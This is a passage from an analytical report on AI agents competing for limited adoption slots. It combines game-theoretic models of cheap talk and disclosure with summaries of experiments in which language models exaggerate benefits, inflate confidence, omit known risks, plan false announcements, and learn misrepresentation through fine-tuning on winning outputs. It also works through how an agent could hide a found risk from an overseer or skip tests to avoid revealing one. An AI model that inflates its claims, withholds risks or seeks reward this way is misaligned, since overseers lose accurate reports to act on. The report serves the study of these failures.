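A coordinating agent could be set up to reject all the proposals and ask for new ones. Whether that would encourage honesty depends on whether the same agents get to propose again. If the coordinator starts new subagents, an agent that admitted its proposal was weak gains nothing from the next round unless it treats a later copy's success as its own. The game-theoretic model doesn't settle whether a language model would do that. Keeping the same agents across rounds would be closer to what the game-theoretic model assumes, although their reward would still have to depend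 on the quality of the proposal the coordinator adopts.

Reputation is a separate mechanism. Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues left it out of their model to show that proposers can still be honest without it. Any later penalty for lying would add to the incentive to be honest.

### Proposers who partly share the overseer's goal

These proposers all get nothing when a rival wins. That assumption may be too pessimistic for AI agents, because developers train them to be useful to the user and they may all be working on the same user's project. *Competitive cheap talk* (Li, Rantakari and Yang, 2016) studies two proposers who share some of the overseer's interests but are biased toward their own projects. The overseer has to adopt exactly one project, in a single round.

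In the model, a proposer's report reveals only which of several ranges its project's value falls into. Reducing one proposer's bias makes both proposers' reports more precise. In the equilibrium that is best for the overseer, the less biased proposer effectively decides which project goes ahead.

The earlier one-round example can show how much shared interest honesty needs. Suppose each proposer also values its rival's success, at a share s of the rival's project value. Lying then raises a proposer's chance of winning by one half whatever the rival has, from 50% to 100% against a poor project and from 0% to 50% against a good one. The lie therefore replaces the rival's project with the proposer's own poor one equally often in both cases. Honesty pays if s times the average value of a rival's project is at least l. (This is an original calculation for the two-value example, not a result from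 Li and colleagues.)

With an average of 2.8 and a poor project worth 2, s has to be at least 0.71 for the proposer to be honest. If half the projects were worth 90 and half 110, it would have to be at least 0.9. Honesty is therefore harder to sustain here too when the projects are close in value, and even a proposer that values its rival's success almost as much as its own will still lie. The overseer also loses less from choosing the wrong project when the two are close.

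### Laboratory tests with people

Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues tested the second-chance model with people at Florida State University. Their first experiment had 277 participants in 87 groups, each with one overseer and two or three proposers. Each proposer privately saw whether their project was high or low and sent one of those two words to the overseer. If the overseer declined every project, the proposers received new ones, for up to twenty rounds. A high project paid $10 to both the overseer and the winning proposer, and a low one paid $2 in the baseline treatment. Each group played the game once.

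The researchers changed one feature of the baseline at a time. In some treatments, low projects were less common, with r at 0.75 or 0.6 instead of 0.9. In others, a low project paid $3.50 or $5, or the group had a third proposer. They measured how often proposers with a low project admitted it.

Adding a third proposer reduced truth-telling by 13 percentage points (from about 85% to about 72%, going by the paper's regression). Truth-telling also fell when low projects paid more, as predicted. It was lower with r at 0.6 or 0.75 than at 0.9, but the results for 0.6 and 0.75 did not differ significantly.

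People who play a game only once may not work out their best strategy, so a second experiment had 154 proposers and 65 overseers play ten times, with new anonymous partners each time. In this experiment, adding a third proposer reduced truth-telling by 21 points when a low project paid $2 and by 24 points when it paid $3.50. The effect was less consistent when people played only once. In one comparison at $3.50 from the first experiment, truth-telling was 7 points higher with three proposers than with two.

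With three proposers, overseers accepted more low projects that proposers had falsely described as high. In the second experiment, overseers accepted the first "high" report they saw in 58% of cases. About one in ten overseers waited until they could tell which proposer sometimes admitted to a low project, and then believed that proposer.

Truth-telling also declined gradually over the ten games. Its rate in the first game was almost the same as in the first experiment, so the lower average came from experience. Proposers' guesses about others' honesty often fell over the same period and were always too low.

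Those guesses matter because the condition for honesty assumes that everyone else is honest. A proposer that expects rivals to lie has less reason to wait, since a lying rival can win this round even with a low project. Suppose rivals with low projects admit it with probability ρ. In the baseline treatment, each rival reports "low" with probability 0.9ρ. A proposer with a low project can lie now, or admit the truth and claim "high" in the next round whatever it draws. Its chance of winning with a "high" report is the same in both rounds, but the project is worth 2 now and 2.8 on average after a fresh draw. Waiting is at least as good as lying if 2.8 times the chance that every rival reports "low" is at least 2.

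ρ has to be at least 79% with two proposers, 94% with three, and 99% with four. These thresholds are an original calculation from the model. Across the treatments in which the theory allows full honesty, people told the truth 70% to 80% of the time. With three proposers, lying was therefore the more profitable response to how people behaved, even though the margin in the table is positive. Proposers who were pessimistic about their rivals reacted more strongly to the treatments, while optimistic ones mostly told the truth regardless.

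In the treatments where the theory predicts only babbling, people still told the truth 40% to 50% of the time. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, also found a large share of truthful reports in a different cheap-talk experiment, even when honesty was not the best response. Many people apparently dislike lying, or at least don't lie whenever it would benefit them. This tendency may be stronger or weaker in language models, depending on their training, so the percentages can't be applied to them. But the reason extra rivals weaken honesty doesn't depend on human psychology, and would apply to any proposer that responds to its chances of winning.

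### Competing with evidence

*Limited Capacity in Project Selection* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015) finds that scarce slots can help when proposers compete by producing evidence instead of making claims, unlike in the results so far, where scarcity only made things worse. In the model, each of two proposers designs a test of its own proposal. The overseer sees both the design and the result, so a proposer can't lie about the result or hide it, but it can choose how strict the test is.

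Suppose each proposal has a 40% chance of being good. Adopting a good one gains 20 and adopting a bad one loses 80, so the overseer should adopt a proposal only if it is at least 80% sure the proposal is good. If there are two proposals and two slots, both can go ahead, so the proposers aren't competing. Each then does best with a lenient test. Out of every 100 proposals, the test passes all 40 good ones and 10 of the 60 bad ones. Of those that pass, 80% are good, which is just enough for the overseer to adopt them.

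The lenient test gives a proposer a 50% chance of adoption, compared with 40% for a perfectly accurate test. But it leaves the overseer no better off than rejecting every proposal unread, because the 40 good proposals adopted gain 800 in total and the 10 bad ones lose 800.

With only one slot, the lenient test is no longer a proposer's best choice. If both proposers use it, the overseer picks one at random whenever both proposals pass, so each proposer wins 37.5% of the time. If one proposer makes its test slightly stricter, so that 81% of the proposals that pass are good, its proposal beats the rival's whenever it passes, and its chance of winning rises to about 49%. The rival then has a reason to make its own test stricter still.

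In this example the process ends with two perfectly accurate tests. Each proposer then wins 32% of the time, and going back to the lenient test would lower its chance to 30%. The overseer gains 20 whenever at least one proposal is good, which happens 64% of the time, so having fewer slots has raised its expected gain from zero to 12.8.

Scarcity helps here only because it changes the tests. If both tests were perfectly accurate to begin with, two slots would bring the overseer 16 on average and one slot would still bring 12.8. It can also do harm when most proposals are good. Suppose 90% are good, a good one gains 50 and a bad one loses 50. With two slots, the overseer adopts both proposals without any useful evidence and gains 80 on average. With one slot it gets perfect tests but can adopt only one proposal, and gains 49.5. (The figures in both examples are original calculations from the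 model's formulas.)

Boleslavsky and Cotton prove that the overseer is better off with one slot than with two whenever it would have rejected at least one of the proposals without further evidence. This also holds for somewhat stronger proposals. The tests are always more informative with one slot than with two, though they aren't always perfectly accurate, as they are in these examples.

### Which of these assumptions fit AI proposers

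The result depends on strong assumptions: proposers know no more than the overseer before the test, any test is free, and a perfectly accurate one is available. No such test exists for claims about future maintenance costs, so competition can't push proposers toward using one.

The closest match in AI is probably a coding contest in which each agent proposes tests for its own change and the overseer runs them, seeing both the tests and the results. If the agents run their own tests and return only a summary, an agent could try several tests and mention only those it passed, so its summary would be closer to cheap talk than to evidence.

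Even an agent whose test results are public may know in advance which tests favor it, like the one in Anthropic's anecdote about Rust. *Persuasion Bias in Science* examined a related problem in a laboratory experiment on people. Participants playing researchers needed an evaluator's approval and could use private information to influence which sample they studied. They manipulated the samples as the theory predicted. Being able to do so always benefited them, although in theory it should sometimes have hurt them. The evaluators' behavior also differed significantly from the predictions.

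Proposers can also affect the quality of their proposals. In a model by Boleslavsky and Carlin, they decide how much to invest in a project's quality and how rigorously to evaluate it. More informative evaluation tends to reduce their investment and can lead to fewer high-value projects. More funding has the same effect. This result is another reason to keep slots scarce, but also a reason to doubt that stricter tests are always better for the overseer.

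Behavior is also harder to predict with ten agents of differing ability than with two. In Boleslavsky and Cotton's two-proposer model, one proposal can look more promising than the other, and a proposer offers more informative evidence when its rival looks stronger. But *Competitive Information Design with Asymmetric Senders* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a related disclosure contest may have no equilibrium when there is a larger number of unequal competitors. Theory would then give no stable prediction about how much the proposers reveal.

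### Risks that stay hidden

A proposer that can't fake evidence may still be able to withhold it. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) describes the two extremes in the theory of communication between parties with opposed interests. No information gets through when proposers can lie without effort or penalty, while all of it is revealed when lying is impossible and the overseer can verify whatever it receives.

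Proposers can have reason to disclose even unfavorable safety reports when nothing forces them to. Suppose every proposer has a report that the overseer can verify, but may choose not to show it. Proposers with the best reports will show them. The overseer then knows that the remaining reports are worse, so the best of the remaining proposers gains by showing its report too. This continues until only the proposer with the worst report has nothing to gain by showing it, so the overseer can infer that a withheld report is as bad as possible.

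The argument fails if the overseer can't tell whether a silent proposer has a report. Suppose each proposal has a benefit of 115, and half of them carry the accident risk from the first section, which has an expected harm of 15. Half the proposers have run a safety test that reveals whether the risk is present. A proposer that ran the test can show the result, but one that didn't run it can't prove that it didn't.

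Out of 100 proposers, 25 have a clean result and show it, so the overseer values their proposals at 115. Another 25 have found the risk. Their proposals are worth 100 if they admit it, but if they say nothing, they look the same as the 50 proposers that never ran a test. Fifty of those 75 silent proposals carry the risk, so the expected harm is 10 points and the overseer values each at 105. Hiding the risk therefore gains a proposer 5 points, even though the overseer correctly discounts silent proposals. The 50 untested proposals are worth 107.5 on average, so the proposers that honestly have no result to report lose 2.5 points each.

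If nine in ten proposers had run the test, silence would be more suspicious and hiding the risk would gain only about 1.4 points. But the gain disappears only if the overseer is certain that every proposer has tested. (These figures are an original calculation.) Extra rivals don't necessarily help either. Boleslavsky and Cotton cite a 2012 model of financial markets by Carlin, Davies and Iannaccone in which competition can make the parties disclose less.

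An overseer who reads only an AI agent's summary is in much the same position. If the summary doesn't mention a risk, the agent may have looked and found nothing, found the risk and left it out, or never looked. Rivals could expose the omission if they knew about the risk, but agents that work separately on different proposals often won't know about it. In Vaccari's own model, two rivals know the same facts, and lying reduces a rival's payoff, with bigger lies reducing it more. Even then, the overseer gets only part of the truth, because the rivals sometimes report honestly and sometimes exaggerate in opposite directions.

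Suppose the overseer could see which agents had run the safety test, for instance from a log of their actions. An agent that had run the test and stayed silent would then reveal that it had found the risk, so hiding it would gain nothing. But the log would also remove the reward for testing. Without the log, an agent that tests has its proposal valued at 115 or 105 with equal probability, averaging 110, while an agent that doesn't test gets 105. With the log, testing leads to a value of 115 or 100, averaging 107.5, which is the same value the overseer would assign to an untested proposal. If the test took any effort, an agent trying to raise its proposal's assessed value would do better not to run it.

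## Language models told that only one proposal will be adopted

Game theory predicts how proposers behave if they work out which claims get their proposals adopted. Language models might behave differently, since developers train them to be honest as well as to succeed at tasks. In the closest test, the Hunger Game Debate, Ma and colleagues compared competing agents' proposals with those from an ordinary debate.

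### The Hunger Game Debate

In each round, the agents read all earlier proposals and then submit new ones simultaneously. The competitive prompt describes the discussion as a zero-sum game that an agent wins only if an evaluator ultimately adopts its proposal. Losers get nothing and "will be removed from the platform". The prompt still lists completing the task as the agent's first priority. The prompt for the ordinary debate leaves out the rules about winning and losing.

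The small group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025. A larger group added six more models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The agents answered hard search questions with one correct answer, wrote research proposals on open questions, and wrote short essays arguing for an assigned position on a social issue.

A separate language model scored each text from 0 to 4 on puffery, aggressiveness (belittling rivals or their ideas), incendiary tone (language meant to provoke fear, anger or urgency) and sycophancy (excessive flattery). The "over-competition" score is the average of these scores. The table gives the results for the group of four.

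| Task | Version | Puffery | Aggressiveness | Incendiary tone | Sycophancy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search | Ordinary | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Factual search | Competitive | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Factual search | Competitive, fair judge | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Research questions | Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Research questions | Competitive | 2.62 | 1.59 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
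| Research questions | Competitive, fair judge | 1.76 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Persuasion | Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Persuasion | Competitive | 1.80 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.18 |
| Persuasion | Competitive, fair judge | 1.14 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

A few sentences of competitive instructions raised the overall score on all three tasks, even though the experiment did not involve fine-tuning the models on winning proposals. Puffery accounted for about half of the rise on research questions and about a third on persuasion, where incendiary tone rose slightly more than puffery did.

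One published example of puffery comes from a proposal to protect privacy with a free software package that "makes any application 10x faster while adding military-grade encryption". Under the scoring instructions, puffery differs from lying because nobody can objectively disprove it, but somebody could test a tenfold speedup. The agent claimed this speedup for software it was only proposing to release, so it stated a benefit without evidence, which is inflation in the strict sense. Most puffery is vaguer, and an overseer can't tell from a score of 2.62 how far to mark down a claimed benefit.

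Ma and colleagues measured factuality separately by extracting the factual claims from each text, searching the web for evidence, and having a language model rate each claim as false (0), partly true (0.5) or true (1). The average rating fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on persuasion and from 0.28 to 0.10 on research questions. On factual search, the share of correct answers fell only from 24% to 20%. The debates also drifted off topic in 80.7% of persuasion cases, up from 14.7%, but did so slightly less often on research questions.

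The fall in factuality is harder to dismiss as a matter of style, but factuality covers any claim about the world, such as a statistic in an essay. A proposal can get such claims wrong without overstating its own benefits. Research proposals also describe work that nobody has done yet, so a web search may find no support even for reasonable claims.

The behavior scores have a similar weakness, because a language model assigned them and the paper reports no comparison with human ratings. If the scoring model tended to mistake forceful writing for puffery, and the competitive prompt made the writing more forceful, the scores would overstate the rise in puffery.

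### Fair, biased and peer judges

In the basic version, nobody comments on the proposals between rounds. Ma and colleagues also tried a fair judge, a separate model that scores each proposal on qualities such as feasibility and novelty, then lists the proposal's drawbacks for all the agents to read. On the persuasion task, the fair judge cut the overall score from 1.18 to 0.71 and raised factuality from 0.26 to 0.36. On research questions, factuality rose from 0.10 to 0.21. Scores on neither task returned to the levels of the ordinary debate.

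The fair judge reduced insults more than exaggeration. On research questions, aggressiveness fell by almost 90%, but puffery fell by only a third. An overseer who saw that the proposals had become much politer could easily overestimate the improvement in their accuracy.

On factual search, adding the fair judge cut accuracy from 20% to 10% with four agents and from 23% to 10% with ten. Ma and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search requires. The judge's instructions may also have contributed. The judge was given the question and the proposed answer, but not the correct one, and had to score how much confidence the proposed answer showed, so its feedback could favor a confident wrong answer.

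A biased judge, told to praise one agent whatever it wrote, made several models more sycophantic. Aggressiveness and incendiary tone still fell, but puffery rose slightly in o3 and Grok 4.

In another variant, the agents reviewed each other's proposals and voted to eliminate the worst. Overall scores fell about as much as with the fair judge, but the voting became more strategic as the group shrank. On persuasion, signs of voting against a rival for self-protection rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third, on a scale of 0 to 4. Open statements of wanting to win rose from 0.05 to 0.80. Rivals may be good at spotting risks that a proposal leaves out, but they also benefit from alleging risks that don't exist.

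### Rivalry and the threat of removal

The competitive prompt introduces both rivals and a threat of removal, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A subagent in a coding tool usually has rivals but isn't threatened with removal. If the threat caused most of the change, tournaments without it would produce less exaggeration than these scores suggest.

Evidence from a different task suggests that threats of removal matter on their own. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had agents earn points from simulated upvotes on the internet memes they chose to post. Some memes were harmful, such as those containing slurs. In one experiment, the researchers gave three models the same 33 events but varied the instructions.

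When researchers added a rule that would remove any agent that missed its points target, harmful choices rose from 29.6% to 38.8%, an increase of 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 17.3). Telling agents to pursue points aggressively, with no removal rule, changed the rate by −2.0 percentage points, and threatening language alone changed it by −3.0. Both of these intervals are also wide. The one for pursuing points runs from −12.2 to 8.2, so a moderate effect of reward is still possible. Choosing a harmful meme isn't the same as overstating a benefit, but the result is a reason to suspect that the removal threat caused much of the effect in the Hunger Game Debate.

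In the meme experiments, models that chose a harmful meme also mostly mentioned harm or risk less often under pressure that included the removal rule. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 100% to 43%. Models called 88% of 92 memes harmful when judging them on their own, but acknowledged harm for only 53% of the same memes when competing for points under pressure. Part of that gap is probably because the first test asked directly about harm, while agents in the second had to raise it unprompted.

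In a closer comparison, Sakib and colleagues kept the pressure but had the model advise a client instead of investing for itself. As advisers, the models stated a risk for a larger share of their harmful choices, an average rise of 12.6 percentage points. They also recommended harmful memes more often, so a personal stake seems to have affected what they disclosed more than what they chose. Each model made only 9 to 21 harmful choices in each role, so these percentages are rough.

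### Four rivals and ten

When the group grew from four agents to ten, the overall score fell from 1.15 to 0.89 on research questions, from 1.18 to 0.92 on persuasion, and from 0.19 to 0.11 on factual search. Ma and colleagues conclude that group size made no significant difference. However, several of the six added models, such as ChatGPT-4o and Kimi-K2, were less competitive than most of the original four, which could have lowered the average and hidden an effect of having more rivals.

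The prediction that proposers become less honest as rivals join, which the laboratory experiments on people support, assumes that a proposer may get a second chance. Losers in the Hunger Game Debate are out for good, so the result may not conflict with that prediction, although it seems to. Without second chances, the theory predicts babbling in groups of any size.

If the overseer trusted the proposers' claims, there would still be no clear reason to expect more exaggeration in the larger group. In the running example with one slot, adding 10 to a claim raises a proposer's chance from 25% to about 46% against three honest rivals (an original calculation). That gain is larger in percentage points than the earlier result for nine rivals, but smaller relative to the starting chance.

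*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested group size more thoroughly, but in games with no overseer, where agents announce an action and then choose one. Averaged over nine models, lying rates showed no systematic trend as groups grew from 3 to 10 agents in three games. In one game, they fell by 8.6 points between the smallest and largest groups. Adding players doesn't change what kinds of lie are possible in these games, so the games don't test what happens when more agents compete for a fixed number of slots.

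Two group sizes are also too few to rule out an effect at other sizes. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to agree on a name, a task with no competition. Results changed unevenly with group size and sometimes settled only above a threshold that differed between models.

None of these experiments varies how many proposals can be adopted. A direct test would keep the same ten agents and evidence, leave out any threat of removal, and vary whether the overseer can adopt one, two or five proposals.

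### Claims compared with beliefs and facts

Zhou and colleagues also tested their confidence-reporting contest on language models, with six agents competing for two places. They held each agent's contribution, evidence and private estimate fixed, then asked the same model to report its confidence under different payoffs. This comes closer to measuring inflation, because there is a record of each agent's private estimate.

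When the payoff rewarded only being selected, the average report was 0.218 higher than under a neutral request, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.196 to 0.249). Of the eligible agents, 95.8% reported a number high enough to cross the cutoff for a place. The comparison uses a neutral request because a model may change its number simply from being asked twice. The evidence was fixed and the agents faced no threat of removal, so the payoff is the most plausible cause of the rise.

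This is the strongest evidence here that competing for limited places leads language models to overstate their case. But the agents reported only a number, and they were told the payoff rule. A subagent in a tournament may be told only that a judge will compare its work with others', so it might exaggerate less.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two bidders each have a private profile of their real skills, costs and delivery times. Both pitch to one client, which chooses between them based on the pitches. An auditing model checks each pitch against the bidder's profile. The default prompt instructs each bidder to highlight its strengths and persuade the client, and doesn't mention lying or honesty.

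Across 50 scenarios and six models, 84% to 94% of single-round sessions contained at least one falsehood. In a sample of 50 sessions, the auditor's judgments agreed closely with those of two human experts. But some figures are hard to reconcile. In a single-round session each bidder speaks once, so the share of sessions with a falsehood should equal the share of statements with one, yet the paper reports 36% to 64% for statements. The two bidders' win rates also add up to 16% at most, although the client must always name a winner. The true rate of lying is uncertain, but even 36% would be high.

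The scenarios also make honesty unusually damaging to a bid. In the published example, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so either would have to admit missing one of the client's limits to pitch honestly. Every bidder has a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the lying comes from competition rather than from being asked to sell. Sellers in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) also invented product details under pressure to win, in 43% to 93% of cases, even when told to be honest.

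### Rising confidence during a debate

Competition may also affect how models estimate their own chances of winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates between pairs drawn from ten models. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen kept the bets private to remove any incentive to bluff.

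Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their chances should average 50%, however skilled the debaters are. The models' average bet on their own victory was 72.9% after the opening speech and 83.3% after the closing speech. By the end of 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chance of winning at 75% or more. Human college debaters in an earlier study averaged 65%, though their estimates varied much more.

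Models were also overconfident when they debated copies of themselves. Their average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2% during the debate, even though the prompt described the opponent as equally capable. When the prompt also stated that the odds of winning were exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%, a smaller increase.

Prasad and Nguyen also showed each side's bets to its opponent. The opening average was 63.5%, almost the same as with private bets, so the models did not appear to bluff. But these bets went to a rival, not to an overseer using them to choose a winner, so a model had little chance of gaining anything by betting high. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found a large rise when the number itself determined who was selected.

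The debates suggest that some inflated claims in a contest may be sincere. A proposer that has defended its plan for several rounds could become more convinced that it is the best, and a penalty for lying wouldn't correct that. However, the experiment doesn't establish that having an opponent raises confidence. Writing three speeches in favor of any position might have the same effect, and agents with no rivals are overconfident too.

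### Announced plans and actual choices

Agents sometimes write false statements in their plans before making them to others. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose its real action. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

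How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke them 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive meal. Its rate was 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where the rates were highest, more than 90% of the broken announcements matched a deception the model had already written in its private plan.

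The planning prompt may have encouraged this by asking agents separately what they planned to do and what they would say in public, which hints that the two might differ. Not every broken announcement was selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the group better off than if everyone had ordered the expensive meal. These games have no overseer or slots, and the announcements concern an agent's next move rather than the quality of its work. They show that a model can plan a false statement, but not how often it would do so in a proposal.

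The games, unlike a typical tournament, let agents see whether earlier announcements had been true. Some models became much more honest over the rounds, possibly because of this. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 continued to break more than 90% of its announcements in the same game, and in another its rate rose from 10% to more than 33%. A subagent that submits one proposal and then finishes is most like an agent in the first round, which has not yet received any feedback.

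## Language models trained on which messages won

A competitive prompt affects what agents write only while it is in their context, but training on adopted proposals can make exaggeration a lasting habit. This can happen without any agent intending it, because some drafts happen to promise more than others and a trusting overseer picks those more often.

Suppose the stated values in the running example also include inflation, which varies between proposals with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5. (Negative inflation means a proposal is undersold.) True values and errors each contribute 100 to the variance of the stated values, and inflation adds 25, or one-ninth of the total. The two winners' claims are about 19 points above the group average, so about 2.1 of those points are inflation.

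If the next version learns to write exactly like the winners, it inflates by 2.1 points on average. If the spread stays the same in every round, average inflation passes 10 after five rounds. True quality could rise too, by about 8.5 points in the first round, if the model can learn what made the better proposals better. The developer would see a model that keeps improving and might not think to look for inflation. (These figures are an original calculation.)

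### The Price equation

As Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, this process follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For any trait that an observer can measure from the text alone, it reduces to:

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an output has, and ω (omega) is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. In the example above, ω is 5 for the two adopted proposals and 0 for the other eight, and the covariance between ω and inflation is 2.1.

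The covariance is zero if inflation doesn't vary between drafts or is unrelated to whether a draft wins. So selecting winners for training can't by itself introduce inflation into a model that never inflates.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with an answer suggested by a user, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right and trained three copies of the model at each rate.

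When the suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three copies followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. At 50%, one of three did. At 10% and 25%, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. Each question had four options, so agreeing with the user beat guessing only at 50% and above. Even then, the model could have learned the arithmetic instead, since copies trained without suggestions got 99% of the test questions right when no suggestion was shown.

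The equation tracked these changes closely, but copies trained the same way still turned out very different from one another. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes between one version and the next, not to forecast them.

If a model's behavior changes after training on winning messages, that also doesn't prove that selecting winners caused the change. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), misbehavior was about equally common among high-scoring and low-scoring outputs in most cases studied, so selecting for high scores should have had little effect. The models' behavior changed anyway, and training them without selection had a similar or larger effect. To isolate the effect of selecting winners, an experiment needs a comparison model trained on messages picked at random.

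### Sales pitches and simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran the experiment closest to training on adopted proposals. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on messages that had won over an audience. For sales pitches, the training had four steps.

1. The model reads one product description and writes two sales pitches for it, reasoning in writing before each one.
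2. Twenty simulated customers compare the two pitches. GPT-4o mini plays all of them, with a different personality for each. Every customer comments on the pitches and picks one.
3. The researchers keep the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discard the other.
4. They fine-tune the model on the pitches they kept, which makes it more likely to write similar ones.

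This method is called rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou also tried a version called text feedback, which trains the model to predict the customers' comments as well. In this report's terms, two proposals compete for one slot, and the overseers see only the proposals.

The researchers trained the models on 1,024 electronics products from Amazon and tested them on another 1,024. In the test, each trained model competed against its original version. GPT-4o then checked the pitches for misrepresentation, meaning claims that went beyond or contradicted the product description. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

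| Model | Training method | Win rate against original | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 50.52% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 55.93% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |

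The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. Llama gained 6.26 percentage points with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came with text feedback, where the gain was 5.93 points. El and Zou kept the abstract's figures when they presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. "Sales" is also a loose term, because the customers chose between two pitches for the same product, so the test can't show whether anyone would have bought more.

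Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation, 57.1%, but almost no competitive gain, so it is hard to describe the result as trading honesty for success. The model may have learned a habit that appeared in winning pitches but didn't make them win, or fine-tuning may have changed its writing for some other reason. El and Zou didn't report a comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

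### Relative increases from a low base

Misrepresentation was rare, so the 57% increase represents a small number of pitches. In a test of 1,024 products, the rate rose from 0.91%, or about 9 pitches, to 1.43%, or about 15. Llama's 14% increase is a change from about 23 pitches to 27. If the true rate had stayed the same, counts as far apart as 9 and 15 would occur about three times in ten. (This original calculation treats every pitch as independent.) El and Zou ran the detector three times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of the detector's inconsistency but not the effect of chance in which products were tested.

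The detector's mistakes also matter more when the base rate is low. El and Zou compared its labels with human judgments on 20 sales pitches, half of which contained misrepresentation, and the two agreed on 18. The detector flagged none of the honest pitches, but ten are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would produce about ten false alarms in 1,024 pitches, which is as many as the detector flagged for the original Qwen. A constant false-alarm rate wouldn't explain an increase, but the rate might rise if training made the pitches more forceful.

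A small relative increase can still matter a great deal if a company sends out millions of pitches. But the sales figures are too uncertain to establish how large the increase was, or even that there was one.

The other tasks provide better evidence. El and Zou repeated the experiment with election statements written from candidates' biographies and with social media posts written from news articles. After training with text feedback, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. That increase is much too large to be explained by chance in the choice of articles. The trained model also won 57.5% of comparisons with its original version, so on this task a real competitive gain did accompany a clear rise in falsehoods.

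In the election task, disinformation rose from 5.70% to 6.97% for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, and from 5.08% to 6.41% for Llama with either method. The abstract again combines different runs, pairing Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share with the 22.3% increase in disinformation from the Qwen run, in which vote share rose only 2.4 points. Populist language, which isn't necessarily false, also became more common.

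In Llama's social media posts, by contrast, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback, yet the trained versions won more often than the original. So a model can become more competitive and more accurate at once. Llama started with far more disinformation than Qwen, and its rate was still higher than Qwen's after training.

That was the only decrease among ten combinations of model and type of misbehavior. If each were a coin toss, nine or more increases out of ten would happen about 1% of the time. The ten aren't independent, because several come from the same trained model, but the overall pattern is more convincing than any single sales result. Most measures also rose when El and Zou described the simulated audience by demographic traits such as age and income instead of by personality.

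### How far the results apply to proposals

In one published example, the original model's pitch for a Garmin watch case doesn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch includes the puffery "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it describes soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentions. An agent that credits its software with an untested feature does much the same thing. A detector that looks for claims at odds with the description would probably miss an omitted drawback, so the figures cover only part of what an overseer needs to worry about.

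Both models have 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models probably have, and each went through its training data only once. Larger models might be better at finding persuasive wording that is also true, but also at finding exaggerations that a judge won't catch. El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini too, but OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its election content.

El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up facts. Using simulated customers is therefore a serious limitation in a study of human customers, but it matters less here because an LLM judge often chooses among agents' proposals. More importantly, a judge in a coding tool may be able to inspect the code, whereas the simulated customers had nothing to check a pitch against.

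### Learning what the grader wants

Training a model on winning messages can teach it a narrow habit, such as calling every material high-quality. It could also teach the model to work out what its judge rewards and provide that. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and they call whatever scores the model's outputs the grader. A narrow habit may stop working when the grader changes, but a reward-seeking model can adapt.

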